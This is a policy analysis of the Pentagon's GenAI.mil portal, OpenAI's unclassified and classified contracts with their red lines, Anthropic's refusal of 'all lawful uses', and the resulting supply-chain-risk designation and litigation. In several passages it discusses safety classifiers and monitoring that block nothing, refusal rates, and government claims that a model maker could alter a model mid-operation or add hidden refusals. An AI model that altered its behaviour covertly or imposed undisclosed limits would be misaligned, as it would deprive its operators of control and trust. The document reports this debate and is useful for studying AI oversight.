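Glassman told reporters that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He compared the problem to measuring how much time people saved by replacing typewriters with word processors. But the department could measure some of the gains fairly easily by giving two teams the same report to write, letting only one use the portal, and counting the hours and errors.

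Typical use appears to have been light. The Department of War reported "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the portal's 1.6 million users averaged roughly 12 to 60 prompts each over six months. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim the same month that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". He may have counted everyone who had ever used the portal as a daily user.

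The closest thing to a public audit is the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report on the department's oversight of AI, though it is not about ChatGPT Mil. The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and the survey ended in August 2025, almost four months before GenAI.mil opened. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

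The Pentagon division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, the month of the OpenAI deal, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is also responsible for spreading AI through the department and helps run GenAI.mil. Officials there thought the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganization. With so few people, it could not examine much of what more than a million users were doing.

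### A second agreement after 18 days

OpenAI told Reuters in February that going beyond unclassified use on GenAI.mil would require a new or modified agreement. On 10 February, the day after the GenAI.mil announcement, Michael told technology executives at the White House that the military wanted AI models on both unclassified and classified networks.

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it late that Friday, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had collapsed hours earlier.

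OpenAI's actions were therefore consistent with the literal wording of what it had told Reuters. Needing a second agreement was also useful because it gave the company another chance to negotiate, and OpenAI has published far more about the resulting terms than about those for GenAI.mil. But the limit to unclassified work was not a lasting position, since OpenAI agreed to classified work within three weeks.

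OpenAI wrote that it had originally stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had been working hard to prepare them. But The Intercept noted that Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Both could be true if the engineering took months and the contract took only days.

In future, a product's availability on GenAI.mil may not mean that it is limited to unclassified work. Hegseth's January memo described the portal as serving all classification levels. When the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies on 1 May, SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that their products would be available through GenAI.mil, although other coverage described the deals as covering classified networks.

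### Three red lines and the wording behind them

OpenAI said the classified agreement protected three red lines, uses it would not allow even if they were lawful: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract. They begin by permitting the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the restrictions that follow are narrower than the red lines.

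| Red line | Published contract wording | What the wording may still permit |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; stronger wording added on 2 March | Monitoring with some constraints, under the original wording |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Directing weapons for which no rule requires human control |
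| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Automated decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The weapons clause applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each use of force, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out.

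Suppose a commander sends out drones to find and destroy tanks within a set area for two hours, and a model chooses which tanks to attack. The directive could permit this after a review. If it does, and no other rule requires human control, the clause does not prohibit it, although OpenAI's red line, as announced, would prohibit it. The department might also argue that a model working within the commander's instructions is not acting "independently", which could narrow the clause further.

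The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure. It would stop a model from making a decision that the law reserves for an official, but it adds no restriction if no rule requires an official to decide.

In response to concerns that the government could change the rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, made the same argument. The published excerpts partly support it. They specify the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the excerpts also give no date for the executive order on intelligence. An unpublished clause may specify which version of each applies. The issue gained practical importance in June, when President Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive.

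OpenAI's July principles also loosened the second red line by allowing human limits on a weapon in place of approval for each action. The two-hour drone mission could be acceptable under that standard. Yet in September the company's spokesperson again described the restriction as a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exception. OpenAI calls the two formulations consistent, but that is true only if a weapon operating within human limits does not count as autonomous or the model is not directing it.

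### The backlash and the amendment of 2 March

The public backlash against OpenAI followed the classified agreement, not the GenAI.mil deal. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that in the days after the 27 February announcement, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 percent, to almost four times the earlier rate, and Claude overtook it as the most downloaded app in the United States. The rise in uninstalls does not show how many users OpenAI lost.

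People were reacting both to the contract and to Trump's order, issued the same day, that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. Many users apparently switched to Claude to support the company. Protesters displayed models of killer robots in front of the Capitol on 6 March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned the next day, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

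Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March OpenAI published additional wording on surveillance. The original clause covered only "private information", so it did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), citing Axios. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also records the department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

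This is the published term that most clearly bans something that would otherwise probably be lawful. An analyst who used the model to track a particular American activist through purchased phone location data would violate it, even if no law prohibited the search.

Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that these words gave the department room to say afterwards that any surveillance of Americans had been unintentional. Intelligence agencies already distinguish between targeting an American and collecting an American's data incidentally while looking for someone else. If an analyst searched purchased data for a foreign spy and the model sorted through the movements of 100,000 Americans in the process, the department could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

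Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance", a term the excerpts do not define. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. His reading seems too pessimistic about purchased data, since the amendment explicitly mentions it, but it is a fair warning about records the government already holds.

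Mulligan made OpenAI's case harder to believe when she replied to a question on X about the contract by saying that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercially available data at scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of such data contradict her. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, was more careful. He said the company was not looking for loopholes but that "the devil is in the details".

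OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The contract wording that OpenAI quoted does not include this promise. Carson did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would prevent analysts working on the war with Iran from using the tools. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could settle such questions.

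It is also unclear when the amendment took effect. Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. OpenAI described its surveillance restriction as contractual in July and September, so the two sides probably signed something. However, neither statement mentioned purchased data or the NSA.

### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI's strongest answer to these criticisms is that it does not rely on the contract alone. It says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards in and around the model. These include classifiers, which are filters that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI says it can run and update them itself. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government use them.

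If this description is accurate, OpenAI has much more control on classified networks than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Mulligan argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". She is probably right about uses that the filters can recognize, because a filter can prevent harm that a lawsuit could only address afterward.

Mulligan also said that the Pentagon had never asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. By her account, it told suppliers they could refuse whatever they wanted, but "just don't try to govern our operational decisions through usage policies". That would explain the GenAI.mil deal, in which OpenAI apparently gave up contractual limits but largely kept refusals. Her account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that the Pentagon had proposed "minimal refusal rates", though she may have meant only the negotiations over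 classified networks.

The cloud-only limit is less protective than it first appears. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment). The Decoder objects that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. An unnamed source told The Verge, which Glover cites, that much of the work of identifying and tracking targets already happens in the cloud, as does almost all mass surveillance.

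Michael said in June that people still chose targets without AI, but that a model could work out the best time to strike by comparing the weather with the positions of American and allied forces. This use fits easily within the limit. A cloud model could do it, and none of OpenAI's red lines would rule it out, because a person has selected the target and can decide whether to attack.

Cleared staff could notice misuse that a filter misses. But they will be few compared with the Pentagon's more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. OpenAI has not said what these staff can see or whether they can stop misuse. According to CNBC, as cited by The Intercept, Altman told employees in early March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

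Trump's June memorandum bars companies from blocking AI systems that troops depend on, which could weaken the technical controls as well. That rule applies much more clearly to a model used for war planning than to one used for travel forms. OpenAI says it can also terminate the contract if the government violates it, but the memorandum is meant to prevent companies from cutting off the military during a war. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained how the right to terminate fits with the memorandum.

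### Whether the red lines apply to GenAI.mil

In its February announcement about GenAI.mil, OpenAI wrote only of safeguards that supported all lawful uses and did not mention red lines. The company has since made several statements that seem to extend the red lines to the portal, but it did not clearly say in any of them that the Pentagon accepted the red lines there.

OpenAI's most general statement is from 8 July, when it said its new principles covered its existing work with the department. It then listed the three red lines as "contractual restrictions" from the agreement it had announced earlier in the year. This was evidently the classified agreement, since that was the one announced with such restrictions.

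On 31 August, OpenAI's Joe Larson tied ChatGPT on GenAI.mil to those principles. He also mentioned "accountability for high-stakes decisions", which is close to the third red line, but he did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Eight days later, The Intercept published Nate Evans's statement that "our signed agreement" reflects the red lines. He referred to "OpenAI technology", which could include ChatGPT Mil. But he used the singular "agreement" while answering questions about contract papers that included the classified deal, so he may have meant only that deal.

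The contracts' structure somewhat supports the broader reading. The Intercept describes the 27 February document as the latest version of OpenAI's existing Pentagon agreement, which the two sides had also modified on 6 February. If that agreement also covers GenAI.mil, a restriction on "the AI System" could apply to both products, depending on how the contract defines the term. That definition is not public.

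The promise about intelligence agencies, however, suggests that the March terms do not cover the portal. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the Department of War said ChatGPT Mil was built for more than three million personnel, with no exception for any agency. If the March terms covered the portal, OpenAI would have had to exclude intelligence staff or reach another agreement for them, and it has announced neither.

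The uncertainty matters most for purchased data. A ban on directing weapons would change little on the portal, but staff could upload purchased location records there. The only published term that clearly restricts using them against Americans may apply only to classified networks.

OpenAI's principles would fill part of this gap if the Pentagon is bound by them. In them, OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis of domestic data, and the use of AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them. An employee who used purchased data to identify and punish colleagues of a particular religion would violate the principles, but using the same data to map those colleagues' movements might not violate them if a supervisor approved and the search had some limits.

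## Anthropic's two exceptions and the argument over who sets limits

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept nearly the same terms as OpenAI for the same platform, and Anthropic refused. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department said Anthropic would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

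OpenAI accepted the clause only for unclassified work on the portal. The department wanted Anthropic to accept it for all versions of Claude, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its March order. That included Claude Gov, which can handle top secret documents. Anthropic would have given up more by agreeing, because the uses that worried it were much more practical on classified systems than on a portal meant for paperwork.

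Claude is missing from GenAI.mil mainly because of the contract, not security standards. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration authorized Claude for data up to Impact Level 5, the portal's standard, about eight months before work began on a version of ChatGPT for such data. Engineers might still have needed to adapt Claude to the portal.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude's training and testing did not show that it was safe for either use.

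Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous warfare because it believed the model was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. This objection might not apply to a later, more reliable model.

One of Anthropic's two arguments about surveillance was also technical. The company argued that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended" and so break privacy laws by accident. For example, an analyst might ask it to trace one suspect's contacts and get back the records of hundreds of people unconnected to the case.

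Amodei also argued that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans could achieve in ways that "existing law was not written to address". An agency that bought millions of location records once needed a large staff to make sense of them, which limited what it could do even where the law did not. A capable model removes much of that limit. Unlike the argument about reliability, this one becomes stronger as models improve.

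In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Its objection was therefore partly moral, and the department's tests could not settle that part even if they disproved a claim that a model is unreliable.

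Michael replied publicly in early February, telling reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things".

### The two companies' limits compared

The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with Anthropic's offer for GenAI.mil and its existing work on Claude Gov. The entry on ChatGPT's refusals relies on Albergotti's February report, published before the product launched.

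| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contract exceptions on GenAI.mil | None published | Two, which the Pentagon rejected |
| Model refusals | Reportedly the same as in the public ChatGPT | Trained into Claude, with different safeguards on Claude Gov |
| Monitoring | Unpublished for GenAI.mil; OpenAI says it runs its own filters on classified networks | Risk scores on Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not see and which blocked nothing |
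| Networks served | Unclassified through GenAI.mil; classified under a separate agreement | Defense and intelligence systems through partners since November 2024, including classified work, until the Pentagon ordered its removal |
| Presence on GenAI.mil | Since 31 August 2026 | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on different kinds of limit, so calling OpenAI lax and Anthropic strict would be too simple. OpenAI gave up its contractual limits and reportedly kept the model's ordinary refusals. Anthropic insisted on two contractual limits that it had no technical means of enforcing.

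If an officer asked for help planning an ambush of enemy soldiers, both OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's offer would permit it, since the request involves neither surveillance of Americans nor an autonomous weapon. Whether the officer got help would therefore depend on the model. On the Army veterans' test questions, the public version of GPT 5.2 refused about twice as often as Claude 4.5 Opus. If the military versions differed in the same way, the officer would be more likely to get help from Claude, even though Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms.

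OpenAI's GenAI.mil contract may allow an analyst to build files on thousands of Americans from purchased data. Anthropic's would have prohibited this, though Anthropic would probably never have found out if the analyst had done it anyway.

Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, but Claude itself might still have declined the analyst's request. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", which co-founder Jared Kaplan described as principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. This training could make Claude less likely to help with surveillance, although it would not reproduce the exact ban in the contract.

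Each company has criticized the other's approach. OpenAI wrote in February that some rivals relied mainly on usage policies. In a 27 February memo to employees, which The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's classified deal "safety theater". OpenAI has published no evidence of how well its filters recognize prohibited military uses.

The Pentagon had some reason to care about limits that Anthropic could not enforce, because a contractual ban still affects people who intend to comply. The department's lawyers would have to decide whether a planned use counted as "mass surveillance", and a contractor supplying Claude to the military might block a doubtful use to protect its agreement with Anthropic.

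### The Pentagon's argument for having no supplier limits

Pentagon officials argue that suppliers should not ban any lawful military use of their products. Elected officials and the commanders under them answer for military decisions, they say, and such a ban works as a veto over those decisions. This argument does not depend on how good the existing law is.

Almost nobody disputes that military decisions belong to the government. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

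But the elected government includes Congress. Some lawmakers responded to the dispute by calling for Congress to set rules for military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Democratic accountability is a good reason for public officials to set the limits. It is a weaker reason to leave them all to the Defense Department, because voters can't judge its most sensitive uses of AI if those uses are secret.

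The claim about a veto is more doubtful. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The best evidence for his concern is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at the meeting that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two limits.

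That arrangement would have been a veto in the ordinary sense, because an officer with minutes to respond to an attack would have had to reach someone at Anthropic by phone and persuade them. Anthropic may have meant the call as a concession, since the ban would otherwise have had no exceptions. But it would have involved a company employee in a military decision, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject it.

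A ban agreed in advance is different because the department knows about it before buying and can plan to use another tool where it applies. The ban also gives the supplier no say over a particular operation unless the two sides disagree about what it covers.

Such a disagreement may already have happened. An unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor that supports the department, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit majority described this as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, and said it left the department uncertain that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the incident less weight. She found no evidence showing what the executive's concern was or that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that the company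 did not object.

The incident shows that even a narrow ban can cause uncertainty at a bad time. Clearer wording would have reduced that uncertainty, and Amodei and Michael were still exchanging drafts when the talks collapsed.

Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into Claude to reflect its own morality, and that these could endanger troops and civilians, according to Lawfare. This is a serious concern, because soldiers cannot plan around a refusal that nobody knows about. But it doesn't apply to Anthropic's two exceptions, which were openly stated contract terms. If anything, it applies more to OpenAI's arrangement, under which the Pentagon has unrestricted permission but may not know which requests ChatGPT will decline.

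The government's position seems inconsistent. According to Katrina Mulligan, the Pentagon objected to usage policies but not to refusals. In court, however, the department treated Claude's ability to refuse as part of the danger.

### Freedom to refuse and freedom to buy elsewhere

Even if a ban works partly as a veto, suppliers may still be justified in setting one. A company is normally free to turn down a contract, and the Pentagon's supporters accept this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). But he objects when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

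The government can legally overrule a company's refusal in some circumstances. On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to meet national defense needs. He did not use it. Doing so would have required the department to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

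Lin wrote in the March order that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could stop using Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

This is a strong reply for GenAI.mil. Claude had never run on the portal, so the department lost nothing it already had there, and staff have other models to use. It is weaker for classified systems, where contractors had already built products around Claude. The department gave itself six months to replace Claude, which suggests switching was difficult. A limit that a customer can easily avoid before buying may become much more restrictive once its work depends on the product.

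Thayer's objection is therefore most persuasive when a supplier adds limits after the military has come to rely on a model. But versions of Anthropic's two restrictions had applied since the department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and the department later tried to remove them.

### Whether the maker knows best

Amodei argues that Anthropic understands how Claude fails, which is a good reason to listen to the company. Developers test their models far more than any customer does and see failures across millions of conversations. If Anthropic says that Claude cannot reliably tell a tank from a truck, a commander would be foolish to ignore it.

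It is a weaker reason to let Anthropic prohibit the use. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force not to exceed the speed at which a wing may fail, but a pilot can still exceed it in an emergency without breaching a contract. The Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's technical warnings without being bound by them, and its own tests might show that Claude works better or worse on a particular task than Anthropic believes.

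The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet say when a language model will make a mistake as exactly as an aircraft manufacturer can state the speed above which a wing fails and explain why. A ban may therefore be the only clear way to give the warning. Also, the people who would suffer most from an autonomous weapon's error are not the ones who agreed to take the risk.

Anthropic's knowledge of Claude is least relevant to the legal argument about surveillance. The company has the expertise to warn that Claude might gather too much information, but it has no special authority to decide how much the government should be able to learn about Americans from data it can legally buy. Anthropic may be right that the law is out of date, but a privacy lawyer or a member of Congress is at least as well placed to judge that.

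### How rivals' acceptance weakens a refusal

OpenAI's deal weakened Anthropic's negotiating position, as did Google's and xAI's. All three companies had already accepted the clause for GenAI.mil when Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns.

If one company refuses and others agree, the Pentagon can usually still do what the first company wanted to prevent. Anthropic's ban would have stopped staff from using Claude to profile Americans, but they could have used another model. The refusal may still have delayed the work or made it more expensive, and it did draw public attention to the question. Three days after the Hegseth meeting, OpenAI announced its own red lines for classified networks. OpenAI might have asked for those terms anyway, but the publicity made it harder to sign without them.

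A single company's ban gives the public little protection and is hardly a veto, because the Pentagon can use another company's model. If every leading developer insisted on the same ban, it would protect people much better, but the companies would together be deciding what the military could do. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would then be a strong one.

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. Their employers had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused.

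### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf objects to companies making wartime decisions at all. Her objection applies to Anthropic's two exceptions as well as to OpenAI's control over refusals. She agrees with the Pentagon that the government should decide, but her worry about models without safeguards suggests a different conclusion, that public institutions should set and enforce limits.

A statute would bind every supplier equally, so no company would lose a contract by being more careful than its competitors. It would also answer the complaint that executives are overruling elected officials.

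Congress has not passed such a law, and in the meantime suppliers cannot avoid making choices, because training always affects which requests a model answers and how. OpenAI made a choice for Pentagon staff whether it kept the public ChatGPT's refusals or removed them. The Pentagon could at most make those choices itself, by specifying the behavior it wants and testing for it. The disputed wording about "minimal refusal rates" looks like a crude attempt to do this.

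The argument about authority is therefore a sound objection to the phone call for permission that Anthropic reportedly proposed, but it does not show that a supplier must agree to every lawful use before selling anything. The department can reject a supplier's terms and buy another product, as it did for GenAI.mil, though it went much further with Anthropic.

### The ultimatum and the ban

At the end of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Anthropic's policy chief said Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". The government has not disputed this account.

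Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day, at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with a post barring anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company.

Hegseth's order, read literally, would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude to answer customer emails. But the government's lawyers later said in court that the ban did not prevent contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley.

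The formal designations were dated 3 March and reached Anthropic the following day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why Michael was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic if he believed it might sabotage military systems. The email is more consistent with the department using the designation as leverage or punishment.

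Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, each with its own procedure for legal challenges.

### Two designations and two rulings

A March injunction in Anthropic's favor remained in force after an appeals court decision in April, because the two decisions concerned different designations, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The laws behind the designations are similar enough that the Congressional Research Service confused them and wrote that the April decision had undone the injunction.

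| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

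In March, Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Her injunction restored the previous situation but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit denied similar emergency relief. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the department obtained AI during a war.

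In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also found that Section 3252 did not cover the company. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it had no evidence that Anthropic could access a model already running on the department's systems. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found that the government's remaining claim, that the department could not trust Anthropic, rested mainly on the company's public criticism.

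Michael pointed out on X in early September that Anthropic remained under the other designation, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorize the action, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

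The statutes differ, but the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, which is central to the free speech claim. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department only gave it more business, and that the department acted against the company only after it rejected a contract term. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place all that time without causing distrust, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo recommending the designation also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

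The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was a refusal as well as a public criticism. Katsas better explains what triggered the ban, since Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term two days before that statement. But Lin's account better explains why the ban was so severe, because a customer that only wanted different terms had no need to bar Claude from every agency or forbid contractors to deal with the company.

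Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had made a similar point at the May hearing. He said that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, and that the law required officials to consider such milder measures first (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The need for speed might justify removing Claude from sensitive systems, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent exclusion, especially since the department allowed six months to phase Claude out.

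### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

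Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its reading of the statute on a dictionary. He argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The statute does list manipulation beside sabotage and data theft, which makes an openly negotiated contract term seem unlike the other items. The majority answers that Anthropic also builds restrictions into the model.

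The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, and the ruling stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

If the ruling survives, it could also affect OpenAI. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal of tasks from government users. ChatGPT Mil probably refuses some tasks too if it kept its ordinary refusals, and OpenAI decides how to train the next version. The Pentagon has shown no sign that it wants to designate OpenAI, which accepted the contract term that Anthropic rejected. But if officials later demanded fewer refusals, the ruling would give them a powerful threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk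 Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Even if Anthropic wins and the department lifts the designation, the department could keep Claude off GenAI.mil until Anthropic agrees to "all lawful uses", because both courts accept that the department may choose its suppliers.
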